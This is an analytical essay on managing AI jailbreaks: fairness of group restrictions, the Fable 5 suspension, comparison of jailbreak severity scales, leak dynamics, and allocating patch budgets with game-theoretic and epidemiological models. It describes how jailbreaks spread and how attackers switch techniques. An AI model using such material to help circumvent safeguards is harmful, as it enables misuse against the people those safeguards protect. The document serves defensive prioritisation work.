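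The developer also has to measure refusals separately in each language. Maple and colleagues built their jailbreak tests on the safety benchmark AILuminate, which has more than 24,000 test prompts for each language it supports. Most of these are plain requests, so the developer would also need to run jailbreak tests in each language.

Tests in each language should also include harmless requests on sensitive subjects, such as questions about medicines or computer security. Otherwise, a model that refused nearly every request in a minority language would get an excellent safety score in that language despite being useless to its speakers.

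### How many harmless people a group-wide rule affects

The best argument for applying stricter safeguards to one group is that everyone else keeps a more useful service. If the developer can identify which group most of the risk comes from, restricting that group could prevent much of the harm that a service-wide restriction would, while affecting far fewer people.

A group whose members are unusually likely to intend serious harm may still consist almost entirely of harmless people. Suppose a service has a million users, of whom 100 intend serious harm. A forum about AI has 10,000 of these users as members, including 20 of the 100. A forum member is then about 25 times as likely to intend serious harm as a user outside the forum, yet 99.8% of the members are harmless.

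The table compares four rules. The figures for the third use Grosse and Ebert's finding that about 28% of weekly chatbot users in the UK had tried to get around a refusal, and assume that all 20 dangerous members had done so. The figures for the fourth assume that a monitor flags 80% of dangerous members and 1% of harmless ones. All the other inputs are invented.

| Who faces the restriction | Dangerous users affected | Harmless users affected | Harmless users per dangerous user |
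|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone on the service | 100 | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| All forum members | 20 | 9,980 | 499 |
| Forum members who have tried to get around a refusal | 20 | 2,780 | 139 |
| Forum members whom the monitor flags | 16 | 100 | 6 |

Restricting only the forum's members is much more precise than restricting everyone, but it still affects 499 harmless people for each dangerous one and misses 80 of the 100 dangerous users. Selecting users by past jailbreak attempts narrows the group less than one might expect, because many harmless people have made them too. Grosse and Ebert question whether developers should treat jailbreaking only as a security problem.

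Evidence about individual behavior works far better in this example. Even so, about 86% of the people the monitor flags are harmless, so a flag would justify a closer look but not an automatic ban.

The kind of restriction matters as much as the number of people. A ban on the whole forum would take the service away from all 9,980 harmless members. If the developer sent only members' high-risk cyber requests to a weaker model, and 2% of the harmless members did security work, about 200 of them would notice a difference. Anthropic tells users when it makes this kind of switch. If a developer restricted a group without telling its members, they would have no chance to object, and some might conclude that the model was bad.

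### Association, errors and moving elsewhere

A group-wide rule penalizes people for what others might do. Anthropic's approval process does this to some extent. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, from October 2026, says an organization might be denied access because of the laws where it operates, the risk that it could be forced to share that access, or the military and police customers it serves. An honest applicant may be unable to change any of these.

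Stricter safeguards for some users are easier to defend at the highest levels of access. An applicant who is turned down loses some specialized features but keeps the ordinary service, and the harm could be severe if advanced hacking tools reached a hostile government. The same reasoning would be a poor basis for banning people from the ordinary service because of their nationality or the forums they read.

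A developer also cannot fairly apply a rule to a group whose members it cannot identify. Anthropic could not check nationality, so an order about foreign nationals became a suspension for everyone.

Verification also turns away some legitimate users. Individuals cannot get Anthropic's Red Team Access, however skilled they are. A small testing firm without a recognized credential needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. These rules make it harder for criminals to pose as a security company, but they also exclude independent researchers, some of whom find and report jailbreaks that the developer needs to patch. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, but this helps only those who can obtain the missing evidence.

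People with something to hide are also the most likely to leave a restricted group. If half of the 20 dangerous forum members opened new accounts that the developer could not link to the forum, the rule would affect 998 harmless people for each dangerous one who remained. The restriction might also persuade members to move their discussions to a private server, where the developer would learn less.

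Trusted access is harder to evade in this way because joining a verified group requires documents and a review, whereas a user can leave a suspected group in a few minutes. It mainly burdens legitimate professionals who have not applied or cannot qualify. A developer can reduce that burden by processing applications quickly. Anthropic aims to answer Defense Access applications within two days and Red Team applications within two weeks, though Red Team applications have taken longer because of high demand.

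## Deciding which jailbreak to fix first

A developer that knows of several working jailbreaks needs a way to compare them so it can decide which to fix first. In June 2026, the US government and Anthropic could not agree on how serious a single jailbreak was. Anthropic, CNAS and the Frontier Model Forum have since proposed scales for grading jailbreaks.

### The Fable 5 suspension

According to CNAS, US officials heard that researchers at several companies besides Amazon had jailbroken Fable 5. When Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access, the Commerce Department issued an export-control order on June 12. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) reports that the order covered both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and took effect immediately. The order required Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign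 national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own non-citizen staff. Anthropic turned off both models for everyone but kept its older models available.

The government did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) relies on Anthropic's description of it as a directive citing "national security authorities". The law firm Greenberg Traurig adds that a US official confirmed the order exists, and calls it the first known American use of export controls for this purpose.

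CNAS quotes Anthropic calling the jailbreak "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" for which the company had received only "verbal evidence". The administration said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". Both statements could be true, since Anthropic was describing how many tasks the jailbreak worked on and the administration was describing who reported it. Neither statement shows how much more an attacker could do with the jailbreak than without it.

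Anthropic addressed that question on June 30, the day the Commerce Department lifted the controls, by publishing its finding that other models could do the same work. Fable 5 returned on July 1. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) names four of those other models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It also reports that CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, confirmed Anthropic's results for the new classifier.

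EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes Anthropic as supporting governments' power to stop a release within a legal process "grounded in technical facts". After the controls ended, the company also promised selected government partners more early access to some future models, according to Quartz (2026).

Both sides could have used a common scale to decide which test to run first, though it would not have supplied the written evidence that Anthropic said it lacked. Checking whether other available models can reproduce a result probably takes days, and Fable 5 was offline for more than two weeks.

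### Anthropic's severity draft

In early July, Anthropic published a draft severity scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which scores jailbreaks on capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponization and discoverability. A jailbreak gets the top score for capability gain, 4, if its output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up, and misuse would have severe consequences. A jailbreak that works on only one vulnerability scores 0 for breadth. The score for ease of weaponization assumes that the attacker already knows the technique, and discoverability covers how easily they could obtain it.

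Capability gain concerns skill at hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill at using language models. A jailbreak could require a very good prompter and still produce work that would help a professional hacker. If only a few of its many answers are good, its capability gain is lower, because the attacker needs expertise to pick out the good ones.

The sum of the scores determines a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0.

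Staff can raise the level but cannot lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has already produced something dangerous, such as an unknown critical vulnerability in widely used software, if the developer cannot fix the weakness soon, or if attackers could combine it with other unpatched jailbreaks. The rule gives only limited protection against a developer that wants its jailbreaks to look minor, because the developer also chooses the four scores that produce the minimum.

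Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would be severe. If a jailbroken model found the same flaw today, the capability gain and the severity level would both be zero, because attackers can already find it with any security scanner.

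By this standard, the jailbreak that led to the Fable 5 suspension would probably have received CJS-0, at least on Anthropic's evidence. The scale, which the company proposed, therefore supports the company's side of the dispute. That is a good reason to have somebody else apply the scale, though it doesn't make the scale wrong. Resilient Cyber makes a similar point about software companies that grade their own vulnerabilities. It would prefer a scale run by a body such as OWASP, a nonprofit for software security, though its author is a founding member of OWASP's own scoring project for AI.

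Comparing a jailbreak with what is already available can also mislead developers when they all do it. Suppose people can get the same dangerous help by jailbreaking either of two companies' models, and no other source provides it. Each jailbreak has a capability gain of zero because the other exists, so neither company has much reason to fix its model. But if both companies did, nobody could get the help.

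### The CNAS and Frontier Model Forum scales

The Frontier Model Forum, founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of its own scale in November 2026. Ferreira calls it "strikingly similar" to Anthropic's draft, though nobody has confirmed that Anthropic helped write the Forum's version. CNAS had proposed a different set of axes in June, while Fable 5 was offline.

| | Anthropic | CNAS | Frontier Model Forum |
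|---|---|---|---|
| Type of harm | Cyber | Any | Cyber |
| What the jailbreak adds | Capability gain | Unlocks | Capability gain |
| How many tasks it works on | Breadth | Universality | Capability scope |
| How an attacker uses it | Ease of weaponization | Depth | Ease of deployment |
| Who can get it | Discoverability | Diffusion | Ease of discovery |
| Result | Level from 0 to 4 | No combined score | Rating from low to critical |

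In the CNAS proposal, depth is whether a jailbreak works for a single reply, a longer conversation or a long task in which the model acts as an agent. The two industry scales have no separate axis for this, although a model that can carry out a whole attack by itself would score well on ease of deployment. CNAS wants officials to use its axes to decide how strongly and quickly to respond, but does not turn them into numbers.

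The Forum scores a jailbreak from 0 to 3 on each of four axes. Capability gain and scope measure severity, and the other two measure likelihood. A capability gain of 3 means the jailbroken model is about as useful for an attack as one with no safeguards. A scope of 3 means the jailbreak works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without redesign. For ease of deployment, 0 means an expert has to steer the model throughout, and 3 means a novice can start an automated attack with little effort.

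Ferreira gives the example of a jailbreak that helps someone knock a website offline by flooding it with traffic. Criminals already sell such attacks, so the jailbreak adds little unless it produces a better one. The Forum does not treat a jailbreak that scores zero as harmless, and expects developers to handle such cases through their ordinary policies and security ratings.

The Forum's scale could still change. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum plans to test it on different jailbreaks and is taking comments until December 21. The Forum advises against relying on the scale before then.

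### What the scales measure about sharing

All three scales have an axis for access, but none forecasts how many people will have a jailbreak next week. CNAS comes closest, since its diffusion axis covers how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak. Its categories range from a single expert team, through less skilled groups that share methods, to open publication. But a prompt on an obscure web page and one at the top of a popular forum would both count as published, although the second might reach a thousand times as many people.

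The Forum's ease of discovery score combines how hard a jailbreak is to discover with how easy it is to get from someone else. At 0, an attacker needs a large computing budget, special access or expensive equipment to find the jailbreak, so the score mainly reflects the discovery probability, p. At 3, anyone can look the technique up, which depends on whether somebody has shared it. If one expert spent weeks finding a jailbreak and then gave it to 20,000 members of a private server, a single score could not show that it was very hard to discover but very easy for those members to get.

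Developers could score how hard a jailbreak is to find by the cost of finding one, which *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) estimates for four models. Cost figures would make the scores easier to check, but they apply only until somebody publishes a jailbreak.

### One jailbreak before and after a leak

The following example uses the Forum's axes and adds the four scores. The jailbreak and its scores are invented. It scores 2 each for capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. It scores 0 for ease of discovery because a trusted tester found it using special access and reported it confidentially.

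The report then leaks to a popular forum. Eventually 5,000 people will copy the jailbreak, and each day half of those remaining copy it.

| Time | Ease of discovery | Total score | People who have copied it | People who will copy it in the next 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day before the leak | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| At the leak | 3 | 9 | 0 | 2,500 |
| One day later | 3 | 9 | 2,500 | 1,250 |
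| Seven days later | 3 | 9 | 4,961 | 20 |

The leak adds three points at once, and then the total stops changing. Staff who looked only at the total would treat the jailbreak as equally urgent at the time of the leak and a week later. Blocking it immediately would prevent 5,000 people from using it, while blocking it after seven days would keep it from only about 39 people who didn't already have it. The later patch would still be useful if the people who already had it kept using it.

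A confidential jailbreak also carries some risk before it leaks. Suppose it has a 2% chance of leaking in the next 30 days, and people use a jailbreak once, soon after they get it. If a leak would lead to 5,000 uses, each day of delay in fixing the jailbreak adds about three uses on average (5,000 × 0.02 / 30).

Suppose the developer also has an equally dangerous public jailbreak that 60 people will eventually copy, at the same pace as before. When it first appears, a day's delay allows 30 uses, so the developer should fix it before the confidential one. A week later, a day's delay allows less than one use, so the confidential jailbreak should come first, even though its total is still three points lower. A developer that recorded the expected harm from one more day's delay could see when the order should change.

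Anthropic's draft treats confidential reports the same way. This makes sense as a description of who has access now, and it lets staff concentrate on jailbreaks that attackers already have. Staff could still raise the level if a leak seemed likely, because Anthropic's list of reasons for raising it is not exhaustive.

However, if confidential reports get low scores, someone who thinks a developer is responding too slowly may publish the jailbreak prompt to raise its score. The developer could reduce this incentive by also calculating the score the jailbreak would have if it were public, and using that score to set a deadline for the fix.

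### Adding scores when harm multiplies

The total harm from a jailbreak is the number of people who have it, multiplied by the average number of times each person uses it and by the average harm per use. Doubling any one of these doubles the total harm.

Adding scores can be correct if the scores are logarithms. Suppose each extra point means a tenfold increase. A jailbreak that 100 people have (2 points) and that does 1,000 units of harm per person (3 points) gets 5 points, which matches its total harm of 100 × 1,000 = 10^5 units. Anthropic describes its levels as exponential, so adding them may be correct.

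This works only if a point multiplies harm by the same amount on every axis. In the leak example, the number of people with the jailbreak went from 1 to about 5,000 while the score for ease of discovery rose by three points, so each point represented about a 17-fold increase. A point of capability gain would also have to increase harm about 17-fold, and nobody has the data on real misuse to check that.

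The scales may also be too short. If each CJS level is five times as serious as the one below, CJS-4 is 125 times as serious as CJS-1. A single popular post can multiply the number of people who have a jailbreak by far more than 125. On the Forum's scale, a post that reached 500,000 people would get the same 3 for ease of discovery as one that reached 5,000.

Adding also lets a high score on one axis hide a serious weakness on another. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a formula that shows the problem:

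score = 10 × (0.25 × V + 0.15 × M + 0.3 × S + 0.3 × F).

V is the share of vendors affected, M the share of models, S the share of subjects the jailbreak works on, and F the average fidelity of the output. In 0DIN's example, these values are 0.6, 0.7, 0.667 and 0.8, which give a score of 6.95. A jailbreak that worked on every vendor, model and subject but had a fidelity of 0.1 would score 7.3, so it would rank higher despite being nearly useless. Multiplying the four values instead gives 0.22 for 0DIN's example and 0.10 for the low-fidelity jailbreak, which reverses the order.

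Anthropic and the Forum both use capability gain to avoid the worst cases. Anthropic stops scoring when it is zero, and the Forum also uses it to limit the effect of the other scores. Neither rule accounts for the connection between breadth and sharing. A broader jailbreak can increase both the harm each person could do and the number of people who have it.

### Lessons from software vulnerabilities

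For almost two decades, software companies have had a common severity scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores each flaw from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber argues that CVSS works well as a shared language but badly for deciding what to fix first, because it does not show whether anyone is attacking the flaw or whether a particular company's systems are exposed. Resilient Cyber cites research that found that choosing flaws by CVSS score alone was no better than choosing at random.

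The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) instead estimates the probability that attackers will use a given flaw in the next 30 days. It draws on more than 1,400 features, including data from companies that monitor attacks. According to Resilient Cyber, organizations that use it can cover the same amount of risk with an eighth of the repair work that CVSS-based strategies require. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has also stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS and now uses SSVC, a decision framework that accounts for factors such as whether attackers are already exploiting a flaw.

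The Forum also separates severity from likelihood, but its likelihood scores measure how easily someone could find and use a jailbreak, whereas EPSS predicts whether attackers will use a flaw. These can differ because people may ignore an easy jailbreak and work hard to copy a difficult one that does something they want.

A similar forecast for jailbreaks could estimate how many times people will use a prompt over the next three days. It might draw on where people have posted the prompt, how quickly it is gaining votes, how many separate communities have it and how often close copies appear in the developer's traffic. Thirty days would be too long, since most jailbreaks on criminal forums last a week at most. The developer would then multiply the forecast by an estimate of the harm per use, so that it did not fix a popular prompt for rude jokes before a rare one for attacking power grids.

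Once an AI company knows the text of a jailbreak, it can search its own records and count the uses, an advantage over most software companies, which cannot see attacks on their customers' computers. But forecasters need past cases to learn from, and developers hold their jailbreak records separately and keep many of them confidential. At first, forecasts might be little better than an experienced employee's guess.

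EPSS also leaves out the circumstances of each organization, and so do jailbreak scores. Resilient Cyber compares a customer-service chatbot with an agent that can change a company's live systems. The same jailbreak could be harmless in the chatbot and very serious in the agent. A developer that sells its model for both uses might need to protect the agents first.

A high-priority jailbreak may also not be worth fixing by itself if users can easily replace it. FAR.AI tested Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 1,500 attacks each, built from more than 60 publicly documented techniques, and found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok and 249 for Gemini. If xAI blocked only the highest-scoring one for Grok, 447 would remain. Random search alone had found 63 of the 448. Many of these jailbreaks probably share techniques, so a fix for a common technique could stop dozens of them at once, including some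 with low scores.

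## Dividing a limited budget

The value of a patch depends partly on which other patches the developer builds, how many groups have the jailbreak and what users do when it stops working, so ranking jailbreaks one at a time does not tell a developer how to divide its budget. Game theorists have studied parts of the problem. For example, *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (Han and Zhu, 2025) models jailbreaking as a contest between attacker and defender, but only within a single conversation. For the rest, a developer has to combine standard results from economics, computer science and epidemiology with the earlier exposure formulas. The worked examples below do this with invented numbers.

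### Equal marginal benefit

The developer wants to choose amounts of effort x₁, x₂, … so as to minimize the total expected harm

H = h₁E₁ + h₂E₂ + …, subject to x₁ + x₂ + … ≤ B.

E₁ is the expected number of exposed users in group 1, h₁ is the average harm per exposed user, and B is the budget in staff hours. Each x is the time spent on one task, such as building a patch or watching a forum.

If another hour on one task would avert 5 units of harm, and the last hour on a second task averted 3, moving an hour from the second task to the first averts 2 more units in the same total time. The developer can keep moving hours this way until the last hour on every funded task averts the same amount of harm and an hour on any unfunded task would avert no more. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) applies this rule of equal marginal benefit to security checks. The rule requires diminishing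 returns, meaning that each hour on a task achieves less than the hour before.

If effort comes in whole units, such as days, the developer can give each day in turn to the task where it adds most. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) restates a classical proof that this produces the best plan when returns diminish. For example, suppose testers have a 40% chance per day of finding a cyber jailbreak and a 20% chance of finding an equally harmful biology jailbreak. Successive days on cyber add 0.40, 0.24 and 0.144 to the expected number of jailbreaks found, and successive days on biology add 0.20, 0.16 and 0.128. With four days, the testers should spend two on each subject, even though their daily chance of finding the cyber jailbreak is twice as high.

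The same reasoning helps set the size of the budget. Many economists study security spending with the Gordon-Loeb model of 2002, which calculates how much a company should spend to reduce its chance of a breach. As *Investing in Cybersecurity* explains, the company should keep spending until another dollar reduces its expected loss by only a dollar. Under either of two common assumptions about how spending reduces the chance of a breach, the best amount is never more than about 37% of the expected loss. An AI developer that counted only its own losses would probably spend too little, because other people suffer most of the harm from a serious jailbreak.

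The developer can account for false positives by subtracting the harm of wrongly blocked requests from the harm a patch averts. Suppose two patches take equally long to build. The first averts 100 units of harm but blocks 1,000 harmless requests, and the second averts 80 and blocks 100. If the developer counts each blocked request as 0.05 units of harm, the net benefits are 50 and 75, so it should build the second patch even though that patch averts less harm.

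### A large group and a small one

A developer can sometimes reduce the discovery probability, p, in one group alone, because different groups look for different kinds of jailbreak or have different safeguards. Under the independent-exposure model, a small proportional cut in p averts harm in proportion to

hnp.

If users share jailbreaks, the expected number of exposed users is roughly sn(1 − e^(−np)), and the harm averted is instead proportional to

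hsn × (np) × e^(−np).

The expected number of finders is np, and the chance that nobody finds a jailbreak is approximately e^(−np). For a given group size and s, the benefit of a small percentage cut in p is proportional to np·e^(−np), which is largest when np is 1. With 10,000 users and s at 0.5, a 1% cut in p spares about 18 users from exposure if the group expects one finder. It spares about 4.5 if the group expects 0.1 finders, because there is usually no jailbreak to prevent. It spares less than 0.1 if the group expects ten, because at least one person will almost certainly still find a jailbreak, and one finder is enough to expose others.

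This can reverse a developer's priorities. Suppose a group of 1,000,000 users and a group of 10,000 both have a p of 0.00002 and an s of 0.5, and the developer has the budget to halve p in only one of them.

| | Group of 1,000,000 | Group of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected finders, before and after halving p | 20 and 10 | 0.2 and 0.1 |
| Users spared by halving p, independent model | 10 | 0.1 |
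| Users spared by halving p, with sharing | 28 | 431 |
| Users spared by halving s instead | 250,000 | 453 |

In the independent model, halving p, each user's chance of finding a jailbreak, benefits the large group 100 times as much as the small group, but when users share jailbreaks, the small group benefits about 15 times as much as the large one. In the small group, halving p reduces the chance that anyone finds a jailbreak from 18% to 9.5%. In the large group, the chance that nobody finds one is still only about 1 in 22,000 after p is halved.

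The large group needs faster patching or less sharing. Halving s in that group spares about 9,000 times as many users as halving p. A patch halves s if it arrives when only half of the eventual recipients have the jailbreak. After a popular post, the developer may have only about a day to release one.

### When small steps lead to the wrong plan

Halving p once does little for the large group, but halving it several times helps a lot. The table shows how many more users each halving spares.

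| Halving of p | Group of 1,000,000 | Group of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 28 | 431 |
| Second | 3,349 | 232 |
| Third | 37,675 | 120 |
| Fourth | 102,210 | 61 |
| Fifth | 124,379 | 31 |
| Sixth | 98,177 | 16 |

Suppose each halving costs the same and the developer can afford five. If it always chooses the next step with the larger benefit, it will spend all five on the small group and spare 875 users. Spending all five on the large group would spare about 267,600. Testing small changes to the plan might not reveal the mistake, because moving one halving to the large group would reduce the number of users spared from 875 to 872.

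Five halvings would cut p by 97%, which may be unrealistic. On one set of jailbreak tests, OpenAI reported an improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra equivalent to a little over two halvings of the failure rate. But even with a budget of two halvings, the large group is the better choice, with about 3,380 users spared compared with 663. The rule of equal marginal benefit fails here because returns in the large group rise before they fall, so the developer has to compare whole projects, such as "reduce p by three-quarters in the large group", as well as single steps.

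Economists have found similar patterns in security spending. The University of Maryland's Smith School of Business (2007), summarizing the Gordon-Loeb model, says companies may get a higher return from protecting moderately vulnerable information than from protecting their most vulnerable information. In an example from *Coordination in Network Security Games* (2012), it is best to spend nothing when vulnerability is very low or very high.

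Vaccine planners face a similar problem. In *Comparative performance of between-population vaccine allocation strategies with applications for emerging pandemics*, Joshi, Rumpler and colleagues (2023) simulated two separate populations, one twice as large as the other. When doses were very scarce, the plan with the fewest infections gave all of them to the smaller population. With more doses, the best plan switched abruptly to giving them all to the larger one. This happened because doses do the most good when they bring a population close to herd immunity, the point at which an outbreak can no longer grow.

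Gavish and Katriel (2022), in *Optimal vaccination at high reproductive numbers*, studied vaccines that give only partial protection. They considered two groups that mix freely but differ in how easily they catch the disease, with too few doses to cover either group. They proved that the best plan always gives every dose to one group. At low transmission rates this is the more susceptible group, and above a certain rate it is the less susceptible one, because too many vaccinated people in the other group would catch the disease anyway. Unlike a vaccine, a patch can stop a jailbreak for everybody at once. But both results are reasons not to assume that the most exposed group should always come first, or that splitting the effort is a safe compromise.

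### Patches that protect several groups

Most patches protect every group that uses the jailbreak, so the developer has to add up a patch's benefits across groups without counting any benefit twice. Suppose it has time to build two of the following three patches, which all take equally long. The figures are the units of harm that each patch would avert in groups A to D.

| | A | B | C | D | Total |
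|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch 1 | 50 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Patch 2 | 0 | 30 | 40 | 0 | 70 |
| Patch 3 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 15 | 55 |

Patches 1 and 2 have the highest totals, but both avert the same 30 units of harm in group B, so together they avert 120. If the developer starts with patch 1, patch 2 adds 40 units and patch 3 adds 55. Patches 1 and 3 together avert 135, as much as all three patches would.

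Computer scientists call this a maximum coverage problem. Repeatedly choosing the patch with the largest added benefit is a greedy algorithm, and it always averts at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best possible choice would. *Maximizing a Submodular Function with Bounded Curvature under an Unknown Knapsack Constraint* (2022) credits the algorithm to Nemhauser and colleagues. The guarantee has three conditions:

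- Every patch costs the same.
- Adding a patch never increases the total harm.
- A patch never adds more benefit when other patches are already in place than it would without them. Mathematicians call this property submodularity.

The greedy choice can still fall short of the best one. Suppose patch X averts 30 units of harm in each of groups A and B, patch Y averts the same 30 in A and 25 in C, and patch Z averts the same 30 in B and 25 in D. A greedy developer with time for two patches would start with X, which averts 60, and could then add only 25, for a total of 85. Patches Y and Z together would avert 110.

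The guarantee improves when patches overlap less. *Maximizing a Monotone Submodular Function with a Bounded Curvature* (2016) gives it as (1 − e^(−c))/c, where c is the largest fraction of its benefit that any patch can lose once all the others are in place. The guarantee is 63% if a patch can lose all of its benefit (c = 1) and 79% if no patch can lose more than half (c = 0.5).

Patches rarely take the same amount of work, so the developer might rank them by added benefit per hour. *CyGATE* (Jiang, Oo and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar ratio for software patches. It multiplies the value of a system by the share of that value an attack would destroy and by the likelihood of an attack, then divides by the cost of the patch.

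Ranking patches by this kind of ratio can lead to very poor choices. If a one-day patch averts 11 units and a ten-day patch averts 100, the short patch has the better ratio. But a developer with only ten days who starts with the short patch will not have enough time left for the long one, and will avert 11 units instead of 100.

The standard remedy is to compare the greedy plan with the best single patch and choose whichever averts more. Baliga, Xie and Byju (2026), in *Greedy+Singleton for knapsack-constrained monotone submodular maximization has approximation ratio exactly β*, proved that this method always achieves at least 42.9% of the best possible result and that no higher guarantee is possible for it. They also advise skipping any patch that does not fit the remaining budget and continuing down the list, since stopping there lowers the guarantee to 35.8%. If no patch takes more than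 a tenth of the budget, ranking by benefit per hour guarantees about 59% without the extra comparison.

These guarantees matter mainly for long lists of candidate patches. Twenty patches have only about a million possible combinations, and a computer can check them all. Estimating the benefits is harder, especially when they violate the submodularity condition. For example, if a group has two working jailbreaks, blocking only one may achieve almost nothing, while blocking both would protect the whole group.

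### Attackers who switch to what is left

Suppose one jailbreak causes 100 units of harm a week and another causes 10. If a developer patches only one, 90% of that jailbreak's users switch to the other and do as much harm as before. Patching only the first averts 10 units a week, and patching only the second averts 1. Patching both averts 110, but a developer that valued each patch separately might not build either.

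Security games help defenders plan for attackers who respond to a defense. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) describes a defender who divides limited resources among targets, such as air marshals among flights, and an attacker who observes the arrangement before choosing a target. The attacker's expected payoff from a target is the average of the payoffs with and without protection, weighted by the chance of protection. If a blocked attempt is worth nothing, a jailbreak family worth v to the attacker has an expected payoff of v(1 − c), where c is the share of attempts the developer blocks.

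For example, suppose three jailbreak families are worth 100, 60 and 20 to an attacker and are equally harmful. The developer can either block every attempt that uses one family or divide the same total effort among all three.

| Plan | Share of attempts blocked, by family | Attacker's best remaining payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Everything on the most harmful family | 100%, 0%, 0% | 60 |
| Equal split | 33%, 33%, 33% | 67 |
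| Equal payoffs | 62.5%, 37.5%, 0% | 37.5 |

The best plan gives the attacker the same payoff from both families that receive effort. The third family needs none because it is worth only 20 to the attacker even without protection. *Robust Solutions for Multi-Defender Stackelberg Security Games* (2022) uses the same principle, covering each target until the attacker's payoff falls to a chosen level.

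In a randomly generated example from *Disciplined Bilevel Programming* (2026), the best allocation found this way reduced the defender's expected loss by about 80% compared with an equal split. This is only one example, and the calculation assumes that an attacker with several equally good targets picks the one that hurts the defender least.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to jailbreaks in *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills*. In their model, an attacker with a particular harmful aim always uses the technique that the defender handles worst. If work on one technique does not help against any other, the defender should spread its effort evenly over all of them. A defender with enough effort to block two of ten techniques completely would instead block 20% of attempts with each. That is better than leaving eight techniques undefended, but it would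 barely slow down an attacker willing to try again.

Patches that carry over to other techniques help much more. If a tenth of the work on each technique also counted toward each of the others, the same budget would block 38% of attempts instead of 20%. If half carried over, it would block all of them. A patch's value against adaptable attackers may therefore depend more on how many techniques it affects than on how well it stops the technique in the original report.

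Wu and colleagues also propose sometimes answering malicious requests with harmless, useless text, so that attackers think a blocked technique works. A community might then waste time sharing it. But if the developer mistook a harmless request for a malicious one, the user would receive a bad answer without knowing it was deliberate.

Real attackers do not always switch immediately. In *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) used data covering two million attack signatures to test a theory of mass cyberattacks. They argue that attackers keep using an old attack until it is no longer profitable, because building a new one takes a lot of work. The data supported their predictions that mass attackers would mostly exploit one vulnerability per software version, prefer simple ones and be slow to adopt new ones. They cite earlier research which found that attackers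 used only about 100 of 50,000 known vulnerabilities.

A developer can take advantage of this delay. While a simple jailbreak still works, most users have little reason to look for another, so the developer could prepare a patch for the likely replacement and release both patches together. People would keep using the first jailbreak in the meantime, so this makes sense only if the second patch is nearly ready or the first jailbreak does little harm. The delay is likely to be shorter for jailbreaks than for software attacks, since copying a prompt takes far less work than building an exploit. The theory does not cover well-funded groups that choose specific targets, who may already have several methods ready.

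Partial defenses can also be a poor investment when attackers respond to them. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) added a rational attacker to a model of security spending and found that the defender's best investment jumped between "all in" and "none" as the system's initial vulnerability changed. It was sometimes worth spending up to the full potential loss, far more than the Gordon-Loeb limit of 37% of the expected loss. This is plausibly because a strong defense deters an attack, while a slightly weaker one only makes it more expensive.

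### When the inputs are uncertain

A developer will rarely know p to within a factor of ten, and in the two-group example an error that large can reverse the choice. The table shows how many users the developer would spare by halving p once, for each of three starting values of p.

| Starting value of p | Group of 1,000,000 | Group of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 50 | 1,163 |
| 0.00002 | 28 | 431 |
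| 0.000002 | 116,272 | 49 |
| Average of the three | 38,783 | 548 |

If the developer considers the three values of p equally likely, it should work on the large group, even though the small group is the better choice for two of the three values. It should calculate the benefit for each value and then average the results. If it used only the middle value, or averaged the three values before calculating the benefit, it would choose the small group.

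If the developer measured p accurately before choosing, it would spare about 500 more users on average than if it always worked on the large group. That gain might not justify weeks of testing. Measurement is most valuable when the best choice in one case would be disastrous in another.

The example is less sensitive to s. At the original p of 0.00002, the small group remains the better place for a single halving unless s is below about 0.012 in both groups. The case for faster patching in the large group also holds if s is only 0.01, since halving s there would still spare about 5,000 users.

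Harm per user, h, is often the most uncertain input, but its effect is simpler, because doubling h doubles the benefit. In the original example, the average exposed user in the large group would have to do more than 15 times as much harm as one in the small group to reverse the priority. If the developer's highest plausible estimate is five times as much, the priority stays the same and the developer can start work without refining h. Severity scores can help estimate h.

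Uncertain inputs can also be correlated. Suppose a private group is equally likely to consist of curious hobbyists who rarely share (s = 0.1, h = 1) or organized criminals who share almost everything (s = 0.9, h = 9). The average of s × h is 4.1. Multiplying the separate averages gives 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, which understates the expected harm by almost 40%.

Simple rules may be good enough when different plans give similar results. Joshi and colleagues found that, in most of their scenarios, giving each population vaccines in proportion to its size did about as well as the best plan or better than uneven ones. Proportional sharing was also safer when planners did not know how fast the disease spread or how many people were already immune. But *When is vaccine prioritization worth optimizing?* (2026) found that the same supply could produce a narrow or wide range of outcomes, depending on how the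 disease spread. A vaccination program could do a lot of good overall even when the division of doses hardly mattered.

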